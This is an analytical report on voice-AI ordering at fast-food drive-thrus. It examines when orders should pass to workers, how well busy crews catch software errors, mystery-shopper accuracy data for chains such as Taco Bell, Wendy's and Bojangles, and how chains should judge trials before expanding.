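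This supports the idea that a restaurant should automate more when its workers are overloaded, as in the short-staffed example. But the model assigns a cost to using the chatbot and none to the agent's time, so an idle agent gets the work. Most chains buy voice AI to save labor, so they would weigh those costs differently. The model also lets the agent switch tasks and return to the first one later, which is awkward with a single line of cars.

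A more serious problem is that Montanari and colleagues assume every chatbot failure is noticed. At a drive-thru, a combo with the wrong side can go to the kitchen without anyone catching the mistake. The policy would count that order as a success and raise its estimate of how well the software handles that type of order. Over time, it would send the software more of the orders on which mistakes are hardest to detect.

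### Allergies

A figure of $8 may be about right for a missing side, but an allergic reaction can kill someone. Suppose *L* is $60,000. With an interruption cost of $0.60, the rule calls for a handoff whenever the software's chance of being wrong exceeds the worker's by more than one in 100,000. No trial in a few restaurants could measure such a small difference, so any order that mentions an allergy should go to a person, however confident the software is.

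Passing an allergy question to a worker helps only if the worker has better information than the software. A cashier's guess that the coleslaw contains no egg is no safer than a chatbot's, so the worker needs an ingredient list or a manager to ask. The software also has to recognize the question. It might detect the word "allergy" but miss "Will this make my son sick again?", which a crew member listening to the order would understand.

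Auto311, a system built in 2023 to answer non-emergency calls to the city of Nashville, combined fixed rules and confidence in a similar way. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Auto311*, worked with the city's call center and chose three triggers for a handover:

- The system is still uncertain about a detail after asking about it for up to three turns.
- The caller repeatedly asks for a person.
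- The caller's words suggest that the matter may be urgent.

Urgent matters passed to a human worker when the wording matched a list of sensitive words and language patterns, which staff could read and extend. This trigger did not depend on the system's confidence.

Auto311 measured confidence by processing the same words several times, with parts of its neural network randomly switched off, and comparing the answers. If they agreed closely enough, the system accepted the result. This works when the words are ambiguous but less well when they are missing. If a truck has drowned out "instead of fries", all the runs may agree on the same wrong order.

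Chen and colleagues used 11,796 recordings to test how well the system classified calls and filled in reports, but they did not test whether it handed calls over at the right time. A drive-thru should set stricter limits. Three rounds of clarification may be fine for someone reporting an abandoned car, but they are a long wait for a customer with four cars behind. The system should also hand over the order the first time a customer asks for a person.

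### What makes a handoff good?

The worker should receive the order so far, so that the customer does not have to repeat any of it, as customers did in the bad handoffs in Google's field study.

Call centers can transfer a caller cold, with no information passed to the next agent, or warm, with the first agent passing on the details. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers and found that they preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. The survey measured only stated preferences, and the respondents weren't waiting at a drive-thru. At a drive-thru, though, a warm transfer should also be faster than a cold one, because the worker doesn't have to take the order again.

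*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) recommends passing on the whole conversation, any partial results and the reason for the handoff. The evidence for this design is thin, since its test included only three handoffs in 517 runs. A worker who is also bagging food has no time to read a transcript. The items entered so far, the one in doubt and a few words on the problem would be enough, for example "chicken combo, coleslaw for fries?, lemonade out".

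The worker could then say, "I have your chicken combo with coleslaw instead of fries. We're out of lemonade. Would iced tea be all right?" The driver can confirm the order without repeating it, and can correct any mistakes in the part the software considered finished.

Before a worker takes over, the sales system has to show the items ordered so far on the worker's screen. In Google's software, the AI session closes when a crew member breaks in, so the worker must finish the order alone. This takes a few seconds if the items are already on the screen, but otherwise the customer has to start again.

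Hi Auto describes its handoffs as seamless. It says there is no "please hold" and most customers don't notice the change, though the voice may differ slightly. This is good for speed, but it means those customers don't know that a person has joined.

### How often should it happen?

Handing off to a worker early protects the customer from a wrong order and a long argument with a machine. *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*, a United Nations University commentary on Taco Bell's experience, describes a failure to hand off, in which the software can't help and the customer can't reach anyone.

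But every handoff interrupts a worker. At a restaurant with 2,000 automated orders a week, raising the share of handoffs from 10% to 20% adds 200 interruptions, or almost 30 a day. At two minutes each, they take up nearly seven hours of work a week. If most of those orders would have been right anyway, the restaurant is paying for the software while its workers still do much of the job it was meant to replace.

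Suppliers also argue for fewer handoffs on the grounds that software has to handle hard orders to improve, as Presto did when it dropped its off-site agents. But software can also learn from handoffs. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system that learns step by step from the operators who take over. When a worker corrects the coleslaw order, the supplier gets a hard example with the right answer, as long as recording continues after the handoff.

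Suppliers can also replay the recording later, with no customer waiting, to see what the software would have entered. A replay can't show how the driver would have answered a question the software didn't get to ask, but that loss is small compared with giving customers the wrong food for the sake of practice. The crew's time is a better reason to limit handoffs, and the cost rule already includes it.

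## Can a busy crew catch the system's errors?

A worker who takes an order has to understand every item before keying it in, so if a passing truck drowns out "coleslaw", they have to ask again. When the software takes the order, it can go ahead even if the worker listening in hasn't understood it. If the software enters a combo with fries instead of coleslaw while the worker is counting change, the worker may never know there was an error.

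To catch an error, a worker has to hear what the driver asked for, remember it until the software reads the order back, notice the difference and interrupt before the car pulls forward. Bagging food mostly occupies the eyes and hands, so a worker can often do it while following a conversation. Taking payment is harder to combine with listening, because the worker is talking to one customer while another is ordering.

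Nobody seems to have published a count of the errors that crews miss while listening to automated orders. The existing measurements of missed errors come from laboratories, hospitals and other workplaces, so applying them to a drive-thru is an inference.

### Does attention fade?

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols missed more submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found a similar decline.

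Declining attention over time is probably not a drive-thru crew's main problem. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline by interrupting people with a phone call, giving them a break or telling them how they were doing. A drive-thru shift is full of interruptions. People also tend to sustain attention better when listening than when watching a display. But urging Mackworth's subjects to pay especially close attention had no effect, so telling crews to listen harder probably won't help much.

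### Doing other work at the same time

A crew's other tasks are a stronger reason to expect missed errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures. When monitoring was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

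A worker who bags food and takes payment while the software takes orders is in much the same position as the participants in the experiment who also had to fly the plane. The experiment suggests that the worker could catch errors well if listening were their only task.

Recent experiments also show people missing AI failures. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 heart recordings with an AI's help. As the researchers steadily reduced the AI's accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly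 about changes.

Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but once the AI had become less accurate, the final answers were worse than the first ones. This effect probably matters less at a drive-thru, since a worker who clearly hears "coleslaw" has little reason to trust the software instead. The failure to notice that a system is getting worse seems more likely to carry over.

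People can also feel sure of work they haven't checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When faulty code passed the visible checks, participants found and fixed the problem in only 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks that had a confidence rating.

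An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If crews behave similarly, an absurd order for thousands of cups of water would make them listen closely to only the next few cars.

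The programmers who found the faults took nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed them, and spent more of that time without typing. A drive-thru worker can't pause the conversation to think. But spotting the wrong side dish is much easier than finding a fault in code, so the programmers' miss rate is a poor estimate of a crew's.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also appears in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and has proved hard to reduce.

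A person can miss an error because they can't distinguish it from a correct order, or because they aren't sure enough to speak up. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that people miss targets more often when they are rare mainly because they need more evidence before they report one.

There is some logic in this. Suppose a worker half hears the software say "fries", and this impression is ten times as likely when the order is wrong as when it is right. To find the odds of an error, multiply the odds before hearing it by ten:

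- If 30% of orders are wrong, the odds are 10 × 0.30/0.70, or about 4.3 to 1. The chance of an error is 81%.
- If 3% are wrong, the odds are 10 × 0.03/0.97, or about 0.31 to 1. The chance is 24%.

In the 3% case, only about 24% of the orders a worker interrupts will contain an error, so the worker may well stop speaking up. That would be too cautious under the costs in the earlier handoff example, where stepping in is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 12.5%.

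Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people on searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, encouraging crews to speak up when in doubt will do little, because workers whose minds have wandered won't feel any doubt.

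A second listener might help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling cases for an AI system missed 51.1% of the targets when 10% of cases were targets. Combining several people's judgments didn't reduce those misses, because more than half of the individual judgments on targets were wrong. A drive-thru crew doesn't need a majority to catch an error, because one worker noticing it is enough. If two workers each miss half the errors independently, together they miss a quarter, but they will miss more if each relies on the other to listen.

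Feedback can make people more or less willing to report rare problems. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which people became more reluctant to report rare hazards only when they got feedback on their answers. Being told repeatedly that there was no hazard probably taught them to expect none. In other experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed. A chain could try the same with crews, using a few minutes of recorded orders that contain many errors. The experiments used visual tasks, so the chain would need to test whether the method works for listening.

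### Twelve interventions an hour, or one

Mystery shoppers have recorded intervention rates of about 30% at Taco Bell and 3% at Bojangles, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. In a lane that takes 40 orders an hour, a worker would step in about once every five minutes at a 30% rate and once every 50 minutes at 3%.

The table assumes that each intervention takes two minutes and that every order needing help contains an error only the crew can catch. The miss rates of 10% and 40% come from the range in the visual search experiments, and nobody has measured them in restaurants.

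| | 30% need help | 3% need help |
|---|---|---|
| Orders needing help per hour | 12 | 1.2 |
| Average time between them | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Crew time if they catch all of them | 24 minutes an hour | about 2.5 minutes an hour |
| Wrong orders per hour if the crew misses 10% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong orders per hour if the crew misses 40% | 4.8 | 0.48 |

The better software saves more than 20 minutes of work an hour. It probably also makes the crew less ready to step in, since they hear about 32 correct orders for each one that needs help. Even so, if the crew's miss rate rose from 10% to 40%, wrong orders reaching customers would fall from 1.2 an hour to about 0.5. If the crew stopped listening altogether, 1.2 wrong orders an hour would get through, the same as with an attentive crew and the worse software.

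The loss of readiness matters most when the software suddenly gets worse. If a menu update breaks the modifier for side swaps, the share of orders needing help might jump from 3% to 30%. A crew that still misses 40% of errors would then let through 4.8 wrong orders an hour, four times as many as a crew used to frequent errors. Laboratory evidence suggests expectations do persist this way. According to the National Academies, several studies found that people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whether signals in the later session were frequent or rare.

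### Do workers lose the skill?

A worker who notices an error must also be able to take over, but may have had little recent practice. The evidence on whether automation erodes skill comes from medicine and is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

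Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors showed no significant change either.

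Taking a burger order is easier than either task, and a worker who did it for years will probably not forget how. Workers hired after the software arrived are a bigger concern. Over an eight-hour shift, the whole crew would handle 96 interventions at the 30% rate but about ten at the 3% rate. A new employee might go weeks without needing to find the modifier for a side swap, then have to find it with four cars waiting. A restaurant could prevent this cheaply by having new employees take orders themselves for a few shifts.

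### What crews say about the work

Accounts from restaurant crews are mostly favorable. Workers and managers in Google's field study welcomed the software as relief, and at Desert de Oro, the Taco Bell franchisee, one employee wanted to see it in more restaurants. A supplier and a restaurant operator published these accounts, and both had reasons to share good news.

Workers no longer have to greet every driver and key in every item, but someone still has to wear the headset and follow the conversation. According to McGraw Hill, someone at Taco Bell had to do this for nearly every order in 2025.

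Critical accounts from drive-thru workers are scarce. CNN warned that workers may not welcome the technology, which could cut their hours or eliminate their jobs. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 workers at a power company's call center in China. AI had relieved them of some typing and memorizing but added burdens, including psychological ones and the work of learning and complying with the system. Drive-thru crews may have similar complaints that nobody has recorded.

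Crews can judge well whether their work has become easier, but they can't reliably estimate how many of the system's errors they miss, because they don't know about the ones they didn't hear.

### When the order taker moves to another job

Chains hope to free order takers for other work. Wendy's said it wanted staff to focus on serving food quickly but declined to comment on whether it would need fewer employees, according to Fortune (2023). An employee was to monitor the drive-thru in its first test restaurant. In February 2025, as Wendy's prepared to expand the system to as many as 600 restaurants, its chief executive said the system "enables some labor efficiencies", according to RetailWire.

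None of this shows that Wendy's left its drive-through lanes with nobody listening. But if a restaurant moves the order taker to the fryer, someone who already has another job, usually the worker at the window, has to listen instead. If it cuts the order taker's hours altogether, it also has one fewer person to cover the window when that worker has to take over an order. A restaurant can make either change without changing the rule that the crew can step in at any time.

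An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this could matter. If a restaurant takes 40 orders an hour and each takes 45 seconds at the speaker, the window worker has 30 minutes of conversation to follow. The worker also spends 40 minutes of that hour serving customers at the window, at a minute per car. If the two overlap at random, the worker is busy with another customer during two-thirds of the conversation at the speaker. The overlap is probably greater at lunchtime, when there are nearly always cars at both the speaker and the window.

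A restaurant can keep the rule meaningful by assigning one person on each shift to listen to the orders, and giving that person work that doesn't involve talking to customers. Someone bagging food is a better choice than the cashier. On a night shift with two employees, there may be no good choice, and the restaurant then has to accept more missed errors or have an employee take the orders instead.

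## How often do the systems need help, and how accurate are they?

Mystery shoppers have counted how often employees step in and how often customers get the right food, but nobody has counted the errors that crews miss. Almost all of these counts come from Intouch Insight, a company that sends shoppers to restaurants and sells the results to chains. It promotes mystery shopping as a way to test voice AI, so it has a mild interest in finding the technology promising but unfinished.

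Intouch Insight has run three studies of voice AI since the start of 2025, each with 120 visits split evenly between three chains. *Emerging Experiences* (2025) covers lunches and dinners in January 2025, the *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covers June and July 2025, and the *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) covers June and July 2026.

The shoppers note whether an employee steps in and check that the main item, side, drink and special requests are right, so their accuracy figures include packing errors. In the January study, every shopper had to change something about the order. Many real customers change nothing, so the shoppers' orders were probably harder for the software than the average drive-through order.

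| | January 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software finished the order alone | 89 of 120 | 72% | 77 of 120 |
| Employee stepped in | 26 of 120 | 21% | 15 of 120 |
| Order accuracy at restaurants with voice AI | 83% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Order accuracy in the comparison visits | 89% | 87% | 86.7% |
| Shopper had to repeat something | 25% | 34% | nearly 30% |

The comparison visits come from the company's main surveys. They cover 10 chains in the first column and 13 in the second. Only the third column compares the same three chains (Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's).

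### How often do employees step in?

The three studies are easiest to compare if we leave out visits in which the software took no part of the order. Employees stepped in on 23% of the orders that the software began to take in January 2025, 23% that summer, and 16% in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on 92 orders, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%, so the drop may not reflect real progress.

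In January 2025, 42% of the shoppers who moved from the software to an employee blamed a glitch. The software added five salads to one shopper's order, and an employee corrected it only after the shopper objected. In summer 2025, employees usually stepped in because of a change the software couldn't handle, a question, or an item that had run out.

These counts conflict with the 40% completion rate that PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) attributes to QSR Magazine. That figure covers the same three chains as Intouch Insight's 2026 study, so both may describe the same visits. But Intouch Insight's counts come to 64% of all 120 visits, or 84% of the 92 in which the software took part. The trends also differ, since the 40% was supposedly double the previous year's rate, but Intouch Insight reported 72% for summer 2025.

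A stricter definition might explain the gap. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), an outline of the full study, lists "Automation vs. true AI ordering" as a topic, so the magazine may have counted only some of the orders that the company's summary treats as complete. This is a guess, and the conflict remains unresolved. For now, Intouch Insight's figures are better to use because the company made the visits and gives the counts. The 40% figure is second-hand, and the total it is based on is not given.

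### Three chains compared

The January 2025 study reports intervention rates of 3% at Bojangles and 30% at Taco Bell, and The Next Web gives 33% for Wendy's. With 40 visits to each chain, these rates correspond to 1, 12 and 13 orders, which matches the study's total of 26. The 95% confidence intervals below show which true rates are reasonably compatible with so few visits.

| Chain | Orders with an intervention | 95% interval | Correct orders | 95% interval |
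|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 1 of 40 | 0.4–13% | 31 of 40 | 62–88% |
| Taco Bell | 12 of 40 | 18–45% | 37 of 40 | 80–97% |
| Wendy's | 13 of 40 | 20–48% | 32 of 40 | 65–90% |

Bojangles' crews stepped in far less often than the others, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The study doesn't show whether crews stepped in more often at Taco Bell or Wendy's.

Nine of the 40 Bojangles orders were wrong, compared with three at Taco Bell. The Next Web leaves out these results and treats Bojangles' 3% intervention rate as a sign of mature technology. An employee stepped in only once at Bojangles, so at least eight of the nine wrong orders went through without intervention. Some may have been packing errors, but a crew that stepped in more often might have caught the rest. Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* also connects few interventions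 with lower accuracy, noting that the chain with almost no interventions scored 11 points below the accuracy benchmark.

Bojangles' low score may not mean that its software is worse. If the two chains were equally accurate, a gap as large as nine errors against three would still occur by chance about one time in nine. Chicken chains also tend to score low. In the main survey of summer 2025, they averaged 83%, with Popeyes at 81% and KFC at 79%, so Bojangles' 78% may be due as much to the difficulty of chicken orders as to the software.

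### Are orders more accurate when an employee takes over?

In summer 2025, orders the software took alone were 81% accurate, compared with 95% for orders passed to an employee. Intouch Insight concludes that employees remain essential for complex orders. That may well be true, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

If the percentages are shares of all 120 visits, the software handled about 86 orders and employees about 25. But employees can't have got 95% of 25 orders right, since 24 correct would be 96% and 23 would be 92%. A group of 22 orders would fit, because 21 correct rounds to 95%, and it would also match the satisfaction and friendliness scores for these orders. Employees would then have got one order wrong out of 22, and the software 14 out of about 75. If the two were equally accurate, employees would still lead by at least this much roughly one time in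 ten by chance.

Nobody assigned the orders at random, either. Employees mostly took over the harder ones, which should have lowered their score, so the comparison might understate how much they help. But people usually step in because they have noticed a problem. Orders with noticed errors move to the employees' group and get corrected, while those with unnoticed errors stay in the software's group. This favors the employees in the comparison, even if they are no more accurate than the software on an ordinary order. Accuracy in the main survey that summer was 87%, so a chain shouldn't expect 95% if employees took every order.

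Customization accounted for 62% of the wrong orders at the restaurants with voice AI, or about 13 out of 21. One shopper in 2026 asked for chili instead of fries, received both, and was charged for the extra side. As with the coleslaw order, a swap was treated as an addition. But people also struggle with changes. In the main survey of 2025, ice requests alone caused 51% of inaccurate orders. Suppliers can use the 62% figure to decide where to look for faults, but it isn't evidence that an employee would have handled the same requests better.

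### Has accuracy improved?

Shoppers at restaurants with voice AI received 99 correct orders out of 120 in summer 2025 and 109 out of 120 a year later. If accuracy had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 18. Improvement is a more likely explanation than chance, especially since the models behind these systems have also improved.

The 2026 result, from 120 visits, is 4.1 points better than the 86.7% from 495 visits to the same chains in the main survey. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better. Judging by these visits, restaurants with voice AI have caught up with the others but may not be ahead.

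The 90.8% must cover all 120 visits, because it equals 109 out of 120 and no whole number out of 92 or 77 gives the same percentage. It therefore includes the 28 visits in which the software took none of the order, and describes the restaurants rather than the software alone.

Shoppers received 11 wrong orders in total. Even if all 11 were among the 77 orders that the software finished alone, it got 66 of them right, or 86%. That minimum is higher than the software's 81% in 2025 and almost equal to the 86.7% in the main survey. The true figure for the sample is probably higher, because some of the 11 errors probably came from the other 43 visits.

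Intouch Insight chose restaurants that were reportedly using voice AI, but an employee took the whole order on 28 visits, almost a quarter of the total. The crew may have switched the software off, or the software may only have greeted the driver, as it did in 7% of cases in 2025. If crews turn the software off whenever the lane gets busy, it will handle easier orders and its results will look better.

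Intouch Insight's *The Evolution of AI in Drive-Thrus* (2024) reports 95% accuracy for voice AI and 89% overall. Voice AI was ahead in 2024, behind in 2025 and ahead again in 2026. The 2024 figure for voice AI covers visits in which shoppers believed they had spoken to software, and the company doesn't say how many there were. Shoppers who didn't recognize the software would have been counted in the wrong group, so the result deserves little weight.

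### What do the companies count?

Checkers and Rally's has halved handoffs from its voice AI to crew this year, according to PYMNTS, which doesn't give the starting rate. The system has processed more than 11 million orders in 2026, or a little over 90 a day at each of about 350 restaurants. At that volume, a drop in handoffs from 40% to 20% of orders would spare each crew about 19 interruptions a day, while a drop from 4% to 2% would spare it about two.

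It is unclear what Bojangles' 98% "success rate" measures. Shoppers there completed 39 of 40 orders (97.5%) without an employee stepping in, but only 31 orders were correct. The company may therefore be counting something close to orders completed without help.

Wendy's reported that 86% of orders were completed without help from the crew. Mystery shoppers found a lower rate in January 2025, completing 27 of 40 Wendy's orders (about 68%) without an employee. The figures could both be right, because every shopper asked for a change, which may have made help more likely to be needed.

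Presto's figure of 15% of orders needing human help in late 2023 doesn't count help from off-site agents, so far fewer than 85% of orders were taken without human help.

The million transactions that a McDonald's franchisee reported measure volume, not how many orders needed help or were correct. McDonald's could soon have better data than its rivals, because PYMNTS reports that ArchIQ will weigh bags before they leave the window. A scale can catch a missing sandwich if the system has the order's expected weight. It can't catch a requested side swap that the software never entered, because the bag will match the mistaken ticket. If McDonald's keeps the weights, it could use them to sort complaints by likely cause. When a wrong order has the expected weight, the software probably made the mistake when it took the order. Otherwise, it was probably a packing error. This method would fail for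 swaps between items of similar weight.

Taco Bell's parent company reports that restaurants with voice AI have sales about 1.5% higher because customers spend more per order, along with a 6% rise in drive-thru satisfaction and better staff retention, according to Small. These results are good for the business, but satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. In summer 2025, 97% of the shoppers whose orders the software took alone were satisfied, although only 81% received the right food. Based on the counts above, at least 12 of the 14 shoppers with a wrong order were satisfied. Intouch Insight attributes this to speed and to novelty, which will wear off.

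### Why completion isn't accuracy

In summer 2025 the software finished 72% of orders alone, and 81% of those were correct, so it completed about 58% of all orders correctly without help. Customers would care more about this figure than about the 72%, which a company could still truthfully advertise.

The intervention rate has a similar weakness, because it depends on the crew as well as the software. Suppose *e* is the share of orders that go wrong during the conversation and *d* is the share of those errors that a worker catches. Ignoring unnecessary interruptions, the intervention rate is *e* × *d*, and the share of orders that go to the kitchen with an error is *e* × (1 − *d*). The invented numbers below show two ways the intervention rate could halve.

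| | Orders that go wrong | Errors the crew catches | Intervention rate | Wrong orders sent to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| The software improves | 10% | 75% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| The crew catches half as many errors | 20% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Customers receive half as many wrong orders as before in the second row and two and a half times as many in the third, but the company can announce the same drop in interventions in both cases. The halving of handoffs at Checkers and Rally's could fit either row. Better software is a plausible explanation, but only an accuracy figure for the same period could confirm it.

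The rate can also fall because regular customers have learned how to order, the supplier has lowered the confidence threshold, or off-site agents fix orders before the crew notices a problem.

Customers also do some of the correcting. In summer 2025, 34% of shoppers had to repeat something at restaurants with voice AI, compared with 22% in the main survey. If a driver says "coleslaw" three times before the software enters it, the order still counts as complete without intervention. In the main survey that year, visits were 85 seconds shorter on average when customers didn't have to repeat themselves, though busy or noisy lanes may explain part of that difference.

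Other customers leave before they order. Chakri Somisetti, a Burger King executive, told a conference that some drive off because they don't want to talk to a bot, according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. The completion rate doesn't count drivers who leave. If 100 cars arrive, ten leave, and the software finishes 72 of the other 90 orders, the company can report 80% completion. If those ten drivers had stayed and asked for a person, the rate would have been 72%. Mystery shoppers can't detect this problem because their job is to stay and order.

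### Which figures belong together?

A chain that wants others to be able to judge its system should publish these figures for the same restaurants and the same period:

- the share of arriving cars that the software greeted, which shows how often the crew had switched it off
- the share of those cars that left without ordering
- the share of orders with an intervention, with crew and off-site agents counted separately
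- order accuracy, separately for orders the software finished alone and orders in which a person stepped in
- order accuracy when employees take the orders at similar restaurants and times of day
- the number of orders behind each percentage, and how the chain chose them

Chains and their suppliers should already have most of the data on how often the systems need help in their sales systems and software logs. Accuracy takes more work to measure, because someone has to compare what the customer asked for with what was in the bag.

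## What should a trial prove before a chain expands?

Figures from a trial describe only the restaurants that took part. Before a chain adds more, it needs evidence that the others will get similar results, and a plan for failures too rare for the trial to reveal. The chain can set an expansion criterion, a result that the trial must reach before the chain adds restaurants or reduces supervision. It should write the criterion down before the trial starts, because afterwards a manager who wants to go ahead can nearly always find a figure that looks good, such as speed, sales or customer satisfaction.

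### From the laboratory to the whole country

Staged rollouts tend to follow the six steps below, although chains often skip or combine some of them.

| Step | Menu | Accents and phrasing | Noise | Staffing | Supplier support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A copy of one menu | Scripts and recordings | Added artificially | No crew | Developers run every test |
| One restaurant | One live menu, with items running out | One town's customers | One lane | A crew that expects visitors | Engineers on site or on call |
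| Small group | A few menus and the first promotions | One or two regions | Several lanes with similar equipment | Company employees | One team that knows every restaurant |
| Franchisee volunteers | Local items and prices | Several regions | Older or different equipment | Crews whose owner wants the system | Mostly remote, with some visits |
| Regional | Nearly all of a region's menus | A whole region and its languages | Most kinds of site | Crews whose owner may not want it | A help desk |
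| National | Every menu | Every region | Every kind of site, in all weather | Every crew, however short-staffed | A help desk with many more callers |

Faults do the least harm when developers find them in a laboratory, where no customer gets the wrong order. Developers can replay "coleslaw instead of fries" over increasingly loud truck noise until the software fails, but they can test only the requests that somebody thought of. A trial in one restaurant adds unexpected requests, stock that runs out, and a crew with other work to do. Extending the trial to a small group of restaurants then helps to show whether a problem lies in the software or in one restaurant's menu data.

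Trial results from franchisees who volunteered need the most careful interpretation. An owner who volunteers wants the system to work and can probably spare someone to look after it. Owners who join later may have neither the enthusiasm nor the staff, and their crews can switch the software off.

When a chain expands nationally, the variety of its customers becomes a problem. *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, an opinion column in Restaurant Business, notes that McDonald's has US restaurants in places as different as New York City, rural Iowa and the Texas border. It argues that differences in dialect and ordering style make a single system for all of them "challenging at best".

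### Why early results may not carry over

The first restaurants get far more help than later ones. A supplier might assign ten people to the first five restaurants, which is two per restaurant, and later have the same ten support 500, which is 50 restaurants per person. Suppose a menu update breaks the modifier for side swaps and spoils 15 orders a day. An engineer who visits daily might catch the fault after 15 wrong orders, while a help desk that takes a week to find it would let through 105.

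Suppliers also use errors from the trial restaurants to repair the software. This is one of the main purposes of a trial, but it makes those restaurants a poor test of the repaired version. The software may now recognize every name that customers in Columbus use for a large iced tea, but none of the names used in Miami. Regular customers at the trial restaurants have also learned how to talk to it.

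A chain can avoid both problems by testing each step in new restaurants. It would choose a few at random, give them only the support they would get after the expansion, and judge the system on their first weeks.

Some faults exist in only one place, so a trial somewhere else could easily miss them. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes what happened when Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurant technology, tried to order a pizza by phone with pepperoni on one half and plain cheese on the other. The AI assistant kept interpreting his order as two pizzas, and he had no easy way to reach a person. He eventually went to the restaurant, where employees blamed a bug that they later fixed.

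A chain that plans to extend the system to 100 more restaurants could choose the first 50 at random and compare them with the other 50 until those get it too. This would avoid the weakness in Wendy's comparison of its first test restaurant with a regional average.

### Three rollouts and their published criteria

Wendy's spent a long time in the laboratory before installing its system, FreshAI, in one Columbus restaurant in June 2023. It then spent "a very long time in that one location" before deciding to expand, its chief information officer, Matt Spessard, told Kell (2024) in *Inside Wendy’s drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster*. Sixteen months after the launch, FreshAI was in 36 company-operated restaurants in two states. Wendy's said it considered customer and employee feedback as well as accuracy and speed, but it gave no threshold for any of them.

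Wendy's next planned a much larger step, from 36 restaurants to more than 500 by the end of 2025, about 14 times as many. During that year it reported just over 160, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Chick-fil-A takes a stand against fast-food drive-thru AI trend* describes the chain as still deploying the system in October 2026. Wendy's may have found problems and held back, as a good criterion would require, or it may have run short of money or willing franchisees. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what result the company was waiting for.

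Dairy Queen tested Presto's system in corporate stores in 2025, focusing on menu complexity, background noise and differences in how customers speak (Stone, 2026, *Dairy Queen Extends AI Drive-Thru Testing Across Franchise Locations*). In April 2026 the chain announced that it would extend the test to several dozen franchised restaurants to see how the system performs in different regions and types of store, which is a sensible question to ask after tests in company stores.

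The results are harder to judge. According to Fox News, Dairy Queen said the 2025 pilots had improved order accuracy and customer satisfaction but gave no figures. A Presto spokesperson said the system can accurately process about 90% of orders, which could mean that customers got the right food or that the software finished the order. A franchisee should ask Presto which it means and whether off-site agents contribute to the 90%. Stone takes the expansion as a sign that the company considers the technology stable enough. That may be right, but a chain should use trial results to decide whether to expand, and Stone infers the results from the decision.

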